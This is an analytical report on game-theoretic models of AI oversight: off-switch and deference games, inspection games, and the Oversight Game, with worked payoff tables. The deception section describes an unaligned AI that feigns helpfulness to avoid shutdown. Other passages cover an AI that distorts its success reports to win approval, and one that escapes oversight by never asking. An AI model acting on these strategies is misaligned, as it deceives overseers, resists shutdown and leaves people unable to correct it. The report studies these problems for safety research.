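The theorem guarantees only that such a pair exists, and other pairs may be just as good. For instance, after hearing the version, the AI could switch itself off if the code was incompatible and ask permission if it was compatible. A user who knew this would always say yes, and the payoff would again be 2. The AI would respect a working off switch, but the user's approval would be a formality. How often an AI waits for approval is therefore a poor measure of how much the human decides.

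The corollary also requires the report to be complete. If the human can describe only some of what they know, as in Benavoli and colleagues' simulations with noisy answers, the AI may still benefit from asking.

Another approach is to make the AI wait whether or not this maximizes the shared payoff. Nayebi proves that an AI that puts deference ahead of its other goals accepts correction in a single round of a partially observable off-switch game. In the file-deletion game, always waiting without a report lowers the average payoff from 7/4 to 1. But Nayebi's AI also has a payoff for truthfulness, and if it could truthfully report the code type before waiting, deference would not lower the average payoff.

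### Knowing more and deferring less

Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more can make an AI defer less. This can happen between two extremes. If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer, and if the human knows nothing the AI doesn't, the AI never needs to.

Their example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

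| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the digit is 1, running the code is worth (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −¾ on average, so the user refuses. If the digit is 2, the user allows the code to run. The AI does best by always asking, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. Running type A code without asking would lower the average to 5/6.

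If the user can now see the whole version number, they refuse on 1.0 and allow on 1.1 and 2.0. If the AI kept asking every time, the average payoff would be (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. The AI does even better by running type A code without asking, which yields an average of (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

With the full version number, the user now allows both types of code on version 1.1. This improves their answers about type B code, which works on that version, but worsens their answers about type A code, which fails on it. Asking the user about type A code used to yield a total of 3 across the three versions, compared with 2 from running it on all of them. Asking now yields only 1, so the AI runs type A code without asking.

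Making the AI less informed can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, which only the programmer knows, and the code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
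| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell all three levels apart asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many. When asked, the novice accepts help and the expert declines it, so the average payoff is 11/6. An assistant that can't distinguish "some" from "many" asks only when there are few and otherwise goes ahead, because on average even an expert gains from help in the combined category. Having less information therefore makes the assistant ask less often, and the average payoff falls to 5/3.

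Messages from the AI can have the same effect. The next table adapts another of Garber and colleagues' examples. The AI knows whether the action is of type X, Y or Z, and the human knows which of four situations applies. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

| Human's situation | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

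(These payoffs are rescaled, and the 3 would be a 2 in the original. With a 2, always waiting ties for best when the AI has two messages.)

With no messages, the AI always waits, and the human allows the action only in situation 4. The average payoff is 60/12 = 5. Performing Z without asking would give slightly less, 59/12.

Now suppose the AI can attach one of two labels to each request, and it uses one for X and the other for Y. The human can then allow X in situations 1 and 4, and Y in situations 2 and 4. No label is left for Z. The total would be 78 if Z shared a label with X or Y, but it is 79, an average of about 6.6, if the AI performs Z without asking, so the AI stops asking about Z. With a third label, it could ask about all three types again, and the average would rise to about 6.9. In Garber and colleagues' version, X and Y can be as rare as we like, so a second label can change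 the AI from always asking to almost never asking. They also give an example in which the AI asks less when the *human* can send fewer messages.

All these results occur because new information lets the two sides separate cases that they previously had to treat alike. They then choose the best set of cases in which to act, which may require either more or less waiting.

The average payoff under the best pair of rules never falls when either side learns more, provided "learns more" is defined carefully. In the game with two digits, suppose the user saw only whether the digits matched, and the AI saw nothing. Together they would know less than before, but the best payoff would rise from ¾ to 1 because the user's new observation depends on both digits. Garber and colleagues therefore call one arrangement less informative than another only if it results from adding noise to each side's observations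 separately, though the noise may depend on randomness the two sides share.

Garber and colleagues argue that the AI deferring less can be a concern even when the best pair of rules maximizes the human's payoff, because the payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about. Maximizing it by avoiding shutdown could then be harmful. A few small tables are enough to prove that better information does not always increase deference, but not to show whether it usually does. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such examples arise in practice.

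### A human who ignores what a request reveals

The best joint plan is demanding for the human, who must know the AI's rule and work out what each request implies. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about what others would do. They also prove that the plan is hard to compute, because deciding whether any pair of rules reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

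They therefore consider a human who decides from their own observations alone and infers nothing from the fact that the AI asked. This human allows the action if its expected value given those observations is above 0. The AI knows this and chooses its best reply, which is easy to compute.

The file-deletion game has the same outcome as before, with a payoff of 7/4, because the request only confirmed the user's answer. In the game with two digits, the payoff drops from ¾ to ½. The three-version and bug-fixing examples do not change. A human who is better informed, or whose AI is less informed, can still receive fewer requests. These effects therefore do not depend on using requests as a code.

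Reporting is no longer symmetrical, however. If this human ignores everything the AI communicates, the AI's report of the code type has no effect, and the AI keeps running legacy code without asking. A report from the human still raises the payoff to 2, with the AI deciding alone. When people don't listen to the AI, only their reports to it are useful, and those reports make their approval unnecessary.

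Information can now also do harm. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, the human sees a number and the AI sees a letter:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

A human who sees the exact number allows the action only on 1, because the action's average payoff on 2 is −½. The AI always asks, and the average payoff of the game is 2/6 = ⅓. A human who sees only whether the number is 3 allows the action on both 1 and 2, because its average payoff across the two is ¼. The AI then asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and the average payoff of the game rises to (1 + 2)/6 = ½. A human who took the AI's request into account would get ½ whether they saw the exact number or only whether it was 3.

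An AI acting in the human's interests could thus have reason to keep this human less informed. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use a more general model to prove a stronger result, that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the human plays optimally.

Tong shows how ignoring a request can lead to an accident. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors reveal whether the shelf's bracket is sound, which the operator on the floor cannot see. The retrieval is worth 430 to the operator if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and the chance of damage is 30%. Going by these odds alone, the operator values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot knows that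 the bracket is damaged but also that the operator would approve anyway, so it goes ahead without asking to avoid the penalty, and the stack falls.

If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found damage, the operator would stop the retrieval. The robot is unsure of the operator's values and sees only an even chance that they would want to stop, but this understanding would still be worth 0.3 × (½ × 840 − 100) = 96 on average. Without it, the operator would refuse only if the chance of damage were above about 34%. Experience can eventually correct the operator's beliefs. Retrieval from a damaged shelf causes a collapse or a dropped item 90% of the time, and retrieval from a sound one never does, so a single accident would reveal the problem.

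The warehouse robot stays silent because its request would have no effect, whereas the file-deletion AI avoids asking because the user would give the wrong answer. Telling people what a request means helps in the warehouse, but it isn't enough in the file-deletion game because the user already responds as well as they can.

### An AI that misleads its overseer

When an AI and a human share the same payoffs, the AI may act without asking or withhold information, but it does so to benefit the human. An AI with its own interests may also have an incentive to mislead the human. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) models this with a multi-agent influence diagram in which a human decides whether to shut down an AI.

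The AI is equally likely to be aligned with the human's preferences or unaligned, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help people. The human sees this choice and then shuts the AI down or leaves it on. An aligned AI gains 1 by helping and loses 1 by not helping. These payoffs are reversed for an unaligned AI. Either type gains 10 if the human leaves it on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The human gains 1 by leaving an aligned AI on or shutting an unaligned one down, and loses 1 otherwise.

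If only aligned AIs helped, the human could shut down every AI that didn't. An unaligned AI that foresees this will help, because helping gets it −1 + 10 = 9, while not helping gets it 1 − 10 = −9. In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues analyse, both types help, and the human leaves on any AI that helps. The human therefore never shuts an AI down and gets 0 on average, compared with 1 if they knew the AI's type. This equilibrium requires at least half of all AIs to be aligned, because if fewer were and both types still helped, the human would do better to shut every AI down.

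Ward and colleagues define deception in three stages:

1. The AI has an incentive to *influence* the human's decision if some policy that is worse for the AI would have led to a different decision, however the human best responded to that policy.
2. It has an incentive to *signal* a fact if it has an incentive to influence the decision, but would have none in any equilibrium if the human observed the fact.
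3. It has an incentive to *deceive* the human about the fact if it has an incentive to signal it, and the human decides differently from how they would if they observed it while the AI kept the same policy.

The first stage lets the human adapt, unlike the control incentive, which holds the human's rule fixed.

The shutdown game meets all three conditions. If the AI helped only when aligned, the human would shut down half of all AIs instead of none. If an arrow ran from the AI's type to the human's decision, the human would shut down exactly the unaligned ones, whatever the AI did. This differs from the human's actual decision to leave every AI on.

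The incentive arises because the human sees the AI's act but not the fact behind it. Changing either arrow removes it, with very different results for the human:

| What the human sees before deciding | What the AI does | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's act only | Always helps | 0 |
| The AI's type | Helps only if aligned | 1 |
| Neither | Helps only if aligned | 0 |

The last row, worked out for this report, also covers a human who decides before the AI acts. Hiding the AI's act or having the human decide first stops the unaligned AI from pretending, but it leaves the human no better off, because the human can't use the AI's act when deciding.

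The second row is an instance of a more general result that Ward and colleagues prove. If one agent always observes a fact, the other cannot have an incentive to signal it, and therefore cannot have an incentive to deceive anyone about it. They also prove that if the AI's act affects the human's payoff only through the human's decision, the human does best when the AI's policy is truthful.

Letting the AI report its type would not help. Both types want the human to leave them on, so an unaligned AI would send the same message as an aligned one. In the file-deletion game, the user can trust the AI's report because the user and the AI both want the right code to run. The corollary about unlimited communication therefore depends on common payoffs as well as on having enough messages.

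Their definition of deception is broad. It covers an AI that is rewarded for precise predictions and gives a diamond's location in coordinates no human can interpret, leaving the human to guess whether the diamond is still in its vault, even though the AI gains nothing from the confusion. It also covers an AI that keeps an intelligence report from a military commander to prevent a nuclear launch, without knowing what the report contains. Ward and colleagues consider this breadth an advantage, because proving that a system has no incentive to deceive in this sense rules out many kinds of deception at once. But many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional, and on that view the diamond example is not deception.

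### Training an AI not to deceive

Later work by Ward and others defines deception more narrowly. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate this definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. Under it, one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the first agent does not believe it.

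They define belief and intention through behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. It intends an outcome if, roughly, it would have been willing to choose another policy had the outcome been certain anyway. By this definition, the unaligned AI in the shutdown game intends the human to leave it on, because it would stop helping if the human were sure to do so. More oddly, the human counts as believing that the AI is aligned, because they leave it on, although they still think it is equally likely to be unaligned.

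Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of preventing deception. The first is a path-specific objective that removes the path from the AI's action to the other agent's decision. In the shutdown game, this would leave an unaligned AI with only its direct payoff from not helping, so it would reveal that it is unaligned and the human could shut it down.

The second method, shielding, starts from a policy known to be honest. Whenever training finds a more rewarding policy, a program checks it for deception in every possible situation and adopts it only if it passes.

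Both methods worked in a small war game. A defender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. With either method, the defender learned to retreat when weak, whereas without them it learned always to stand its ground, which hid its weakness.

Only shielding worked in the second game, where one agent knows a number from 0 to 2 and another has to bet on it. The first agent earns a reward when the bet is right, but 10% of the time it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. The first agent learned nothing with the path-specific objective, because it could earn rewards only by influencing the bet. It learned to report the number truthfully every time when shielding was used.

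Sahbane and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. Their games last one step, the other agent's policy is fixed, and checking every situation may be impossible in realistic settings. Shielding also requires comparing the other agent's beliefs with the truth. This is easy in a simulation, where the program can read every variable, but a human overseer would need to know the AI's true type to make the comparison, and an overseer who knew that would not need the shield.

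## Oversight chosen without seeing the AI's move

An overseer responsible for thousands of actions a day cannot look at each one before deciding whether it needs checking. The overseer chooses which actions to check without knowing what the AI has done, and the AI acts without knowing which ones will be checked. When the moves are simultaneous like this, neither side can influence or respond to the other's choice, but each has to guess the other's decision rule.

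### A checking game

In the following game, invented for this report, an AI can do a task properly or take a shortcut, and a human can check the work or skip the check. Each cell gives the AI's payoff, then the human's.

| | Human checks | Human skips |
|---|---|---|
| AI complies | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| AI takes a shortcut | 0, 1 | 2, −2 |

When the AI and the human move simultaneously, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the AI always complies, the human stops checking. The AI then takes shortcuts, so the human resumes checking and the AI returns to complying. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize. If the AI complies with probability p, the human gets an average of 2p − 2(1 − p) from skipping the check and 1 from checking, which are equal when p = ¾. If the human checks with probability c, the AI gets an average of 2(1 − c) from a shortcut and 1 from complying, which are equal when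 c = ½. Each side gets 1 on average, and one task in eight contains a shortcut that the human doesn't catch.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among its uses. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives a general version. Players also randomize in its only equilibrium, so some violations always remain.

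| Order | What happens | AI, human |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | AI complies ¾ of the time, human checks ½ of the time | 1, 1 |
| AI-first | AI complies, human skips | 1, 2 |
| Human-first | Human checks, AI complies | 1, 1 |

If the human sees the AI's action before deciding whether to check, they check only when the AI has taken a shortcut, so the AI complies and the human doesn't need to check. If the AI sees the human's choice first, it takes a shortcut whenever the human skips the check, so the human has to check every time. The human therefore does better moving second, unlike the user in the feed game, who did better moving first.

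When the human moves first, the AI has a response incentive on the human's choice, but it is an incentive to behave well only when the human is checking. When the AI moves first, it has no control incentive on the check, because its payoff from complying is 1 whether or not the human checks. However, only the human's readiness to check deters the AI from taking the shortcut.

Seeing every action raises the human's payoff by 1, but checking sound work lowers it by the same amount. The AI-first order is therefore useful only if the human has a way to see what the AI did that lowers the payoff less than checking does.

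Asking the AI takes little effort, but it gives the AI a reason to distort its answer. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) models an AI that reports its chance of success before a human decides whether to let it act alone. The AI loses more when its report is less accurate, but gains from approval. As an invented example, suppose it loses the square of its error and gains 0.04 from approval, and the human approves reports of at least 0.8. An AI whose true chance is between 0.6 and 0.8 will then report 0.8.

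### Penalties and announced checks

Harsher punishment does not make the AI comply more often in the simultaneous game. If the AI's payoff for a caught shortcut is −2 instead of 0, it is indifferent between complying and taking the shortcut when the human checks a quarter of the time. The human therefore checks half as often as before, the AI still complies three-quarters of the time, and undetected shortcuts rise from 1 in 8 tasks to 3 in 16. Making checks easier for the human does increase compliance. If the human's payoff for checking were 1.5 instead of 1, the AI would have to comply seven-eighths of the time to keep the human indifferent.

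Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a model of AI training. A "solver" answers questions, and an "auditor" decides whether to send an answer for closer examination. In equilibrium, the solver behaves well with probability

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm),

which depends only on the auditor's payoffs. A harsher penalty for the solver reduces auditing and leaves this probability unchanged. Training does not generally settle at the equilibrium anyway, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting both sides' rewards as training proceeds. On programming problems, this reduced a small language model's hallucinations by as much as 52% compared with their best baselines.

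The human can also do better by announcing how often they will check, if the AI believes it. In the original checking game, a known rate just above one-half makes the AI comply every time, even though it still doesn't know whether the human will check any particular task. The human's average payoff rises from 1 to almost 1.5. Von Stengel calls this "inspector leadership" and proves a similar result for inspections spread over many periods. Penalties now help the human too. With the −2 penalty, a rate just above one-quarter is enough to make the AI comply, and the human gets almost 1.75.

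### The Oversight Game

A check in these games works whether or not the AI cooperates. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), however, the human can intervene only if the AI asks. A pretrained AI that cannot be retrained proposes an action in each state. A control layer then decides for the AI whether to *play* (carry out the proposal) or *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*.

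| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | Proposal goes ahead | Proposal goes ahead |
| AI asks | Proposal goes ahead | Human may replace it or shut the AI down |

The executed action determines the next state, and a shutdown is permanent. Both sides collect rewards at every step, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. The general model allows any rewards. For practical use, Overman and Bayati propose giving both sides the same reward, with a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and for overseeing. The human needs to recognize unsafe actions but doesn't need to know how to do the task.

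They justify the simultaneous order by noting that people cannot monitor every decision in real time and that an AI has to act without permission to be useful. But "oversee" only means being ready to step in if asked, so an AI that always plays and never asks escapes oversight, however vigilant the human is.

Overman and Bayati recover the off-switch game by making the human always oversee and limiting oversight to allowing the AI's proposal or shutting the AI down. Playing in the Oversight Game then corresponds to acting at once in the off-switch game, and asking corresponds to waiting. This reproduces the off-switch game's moves, except for the AI's option of switching itself off. It does not reproduce the original reason for waiting, which is that the human knows the action's value and the AI does not. In the Oversight Game, both see the same state, and the AI learns from its rewards when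 it does better by asking.

### When more autonomy does no harm

The main theorem concerns an AI that switches from asking to playing in one state while the human's rule stays fixed. If two conditions hold, a switch that benefits the AI cannot harm the human.

One condition is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, meaning that there is a single function Φ of both sides' rules such that when either side alone changes its rule, its expected payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. The other is the *ask-burden assumption*, which is that the part of the human's payoff not included in Φ doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. The proof is that if the AI gains from this switch, Φ rises, and since the rest of the human's payoff doesn't fall, the human gains too.

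Overman and Bayati defend the ask-burden assumption on the ground that people do not benefit from being asked for its own sake. It is much stronger than that. The change in Φ equals the AI's gain, so the assumption amounts to

human's gain from the switch ≥ AI's gain from the switch.

Once we assume this, the theorem follows immediately, with or without a potential function.

The potential condition alone does not prevent the AI from gaining at the human's expense. Suppose playing raises the AI's payoff by 1 and lowers the human's by 5, whatever the human does. This is a potential game, with Φ equal to the AI's payoff. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *The Oversight Game* mentions only the potential condition, but the proof needs both conditions.

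Two sides with identical rewards meet both conditions, but then anything that benefits one obviously benefits the other. Most of the interesting cases fall outside the theorem. The checking game is not a potential game, because every finite potential game has an equilibrium in which neither side randomizes, and the checking game has none. An off-switch AI with a private bonus violates the ask-burden assumption, because the bonus makes acting instead of waiting better for the AI than for the human.

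Overman and Bayati give one example in which the human and the AI have different rewards. In it, oversight always means shutdown, and only the human is penalized for a request. The example satisfies the ask-burden assumption if the human values each proposed action, including its consequences, at least as highly as the AI does. This condition excludes an AI that values a harmful action more than the human does. They must separately assume that the game has a potential function.

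A relaxed version of the conditions lets each side's reward differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step. A switch to autonomy that benefits the AI can then reduce the human's discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). In one of the paper's experiments, κ is 0.5. With γ at 0.99, the bound is 200, the penalty for four safety violations. Treating the two sides' private costs separately lowers the bound to 110, which is still more than the penalty for two violations.

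### A safe equilibrium and an unsafe one

When the AI and the overseer move simultaneously, they face a coordination problem even if their rewards are identical. The table applies the penalties from Overman and Bayati's first experiment to a single dangerous state: 50 for a violation, 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for overseeing. Both sides receive the payoff shown, and a correction is always safe.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
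|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.05 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.15 |

The best outcome is for the AI to ask and the human to oversee, but there is also an equilibrium in which the AI plays and the human trusts. The AI gains nothing by asking a human who will trust it anyway, and the human gains nothing by overseeing an AI that never asks. The main theorem holds here but offers little reassurance. If the human trusts, an AI that stops asking raises both sides' payoffs by 0.1, and the violation happens either way.

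Overman and Bayati prove that the best joint plan is safe and uses no more oversight than safety requires. But they guarantee only that learning will bring the two sides toward some equilibrium, which could be the unsafe one. Small changes in behavior are enough to upset the unsafe equilibrium. The AI does better by asking if the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time, and the human does better by overseeing if the AI asks more than 0.1% of the time. Learners that start out trying every action should therefore move away from it, but a human who stopped paying attention long ago might not.

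The proof about the best plan also requires a large enough penalty. In the 2025 version, the penalty had to exceed (0.1 + 0.05)/(1 − γ), or 15 with these values. A 2026 revision divides this threshold by the smallest chance of a violation under any unsafe plan, because a plan that rarely causes a violation rarely incurs the penalty. If that chance were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 150, three times the penalty used in the experiment. The revised proof still does not account for discounting, which shrinks the penalty for later violations, so the true requirement may be higher.

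Adding an observation arrow in either direction removes the unsafe equilibrium if we require subgame perfection. When the AI moves first, it asks because the human will oversee after seeing a request. When the human moves first, they get ready to oversee because the AI will ask once it sees that they are ready. Having the AI move first looks practical, because its request can serve as an alert and the human doesn't have to watch anything until it arrives.

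Tong, who builds on this interface, shows what happens if the human's response to a request lags by one round. Suppose the warehouse robot faces the same damaged bracket again and again. When it first asks, the operator has already decided to trust it, so the harmful retrieval goes ahead. But the operator now knows that the bracket is damaged and stops the next retrieval. If the next round counts 90% as much as the current one, asking every time beats never asking when the chance that the operator would want to stop is above about 13%. The threshold is 12% for an operator who can respond at once, so the lag barely changes the robot's incentive, and its main harm is that it lets the first accident happen.

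### Experiments with simulated overseers

In their first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained a program to cross a 15 × 15 grid divided into four rooms. They then declared a quarter of the open squares off limits without retraining the program, so its usual route became unsafe. Two new learners took the roles of the AI and the human. When the AI asked and the human oversaw, the system made a random safe move.

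Violations fell to zero over 10,000 rounds of training. Both learners were cautious at first, then began to play and trust in safe squares after about 3,500 rounds. The system still reached the goal, but less efficiently, because some of its moves were random. Overman and Bayati prove that if nobody shuts the system down and each correction loses at most ε of the original task's value, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99.

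Violations also fell to zero when the two sides had different penalties. Asking carried a penalty of 0.05 for the AI alone, and overseeing carried a penalty of 0.5 for the human alone. The AI ended up asking at about 40% of steps and the human overseeing at about 32%, so some requests had no effect.

The 2026 revision adds an experiment with language models. It uses 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for AI agents. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a sequence of about ten states, typically with two risky decisions. In one scenario, a user asks the AI to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. Two separately trained versions of the same Qwen3 model played the AI and the human. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3.

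For the smart-lock task, never asking yields −32 on average and always asking yields about −18. Asking only at the two risky decisions yields about 10.5. (The paper gives 21, but that doesn't fit the costs it uses for the other two strategies.) The models learned this selective approach. Averaged over the ten successful runs reported, these were the rates after training:

| | AI asks | Human oversees |
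|---|---|---|
| Risky states | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Safe states | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The prompts told both models to be careful with ambiguous or risky tasks, and before training the AI already asked, and the simulated human already oversaw, about 85% of the time in risky states. Training mostly taught them to stop doing so in safe states, where both rates had started at 40–50%. Because the pair was already cautious in risky states, the experiment doesn't show whether training can move a pair out of the unsafe equilibrium. The simulated human also ran on the same underlying model as the AI, which probably made the two more likely to recognize the same states as risky than an AI and a real overseer would be.
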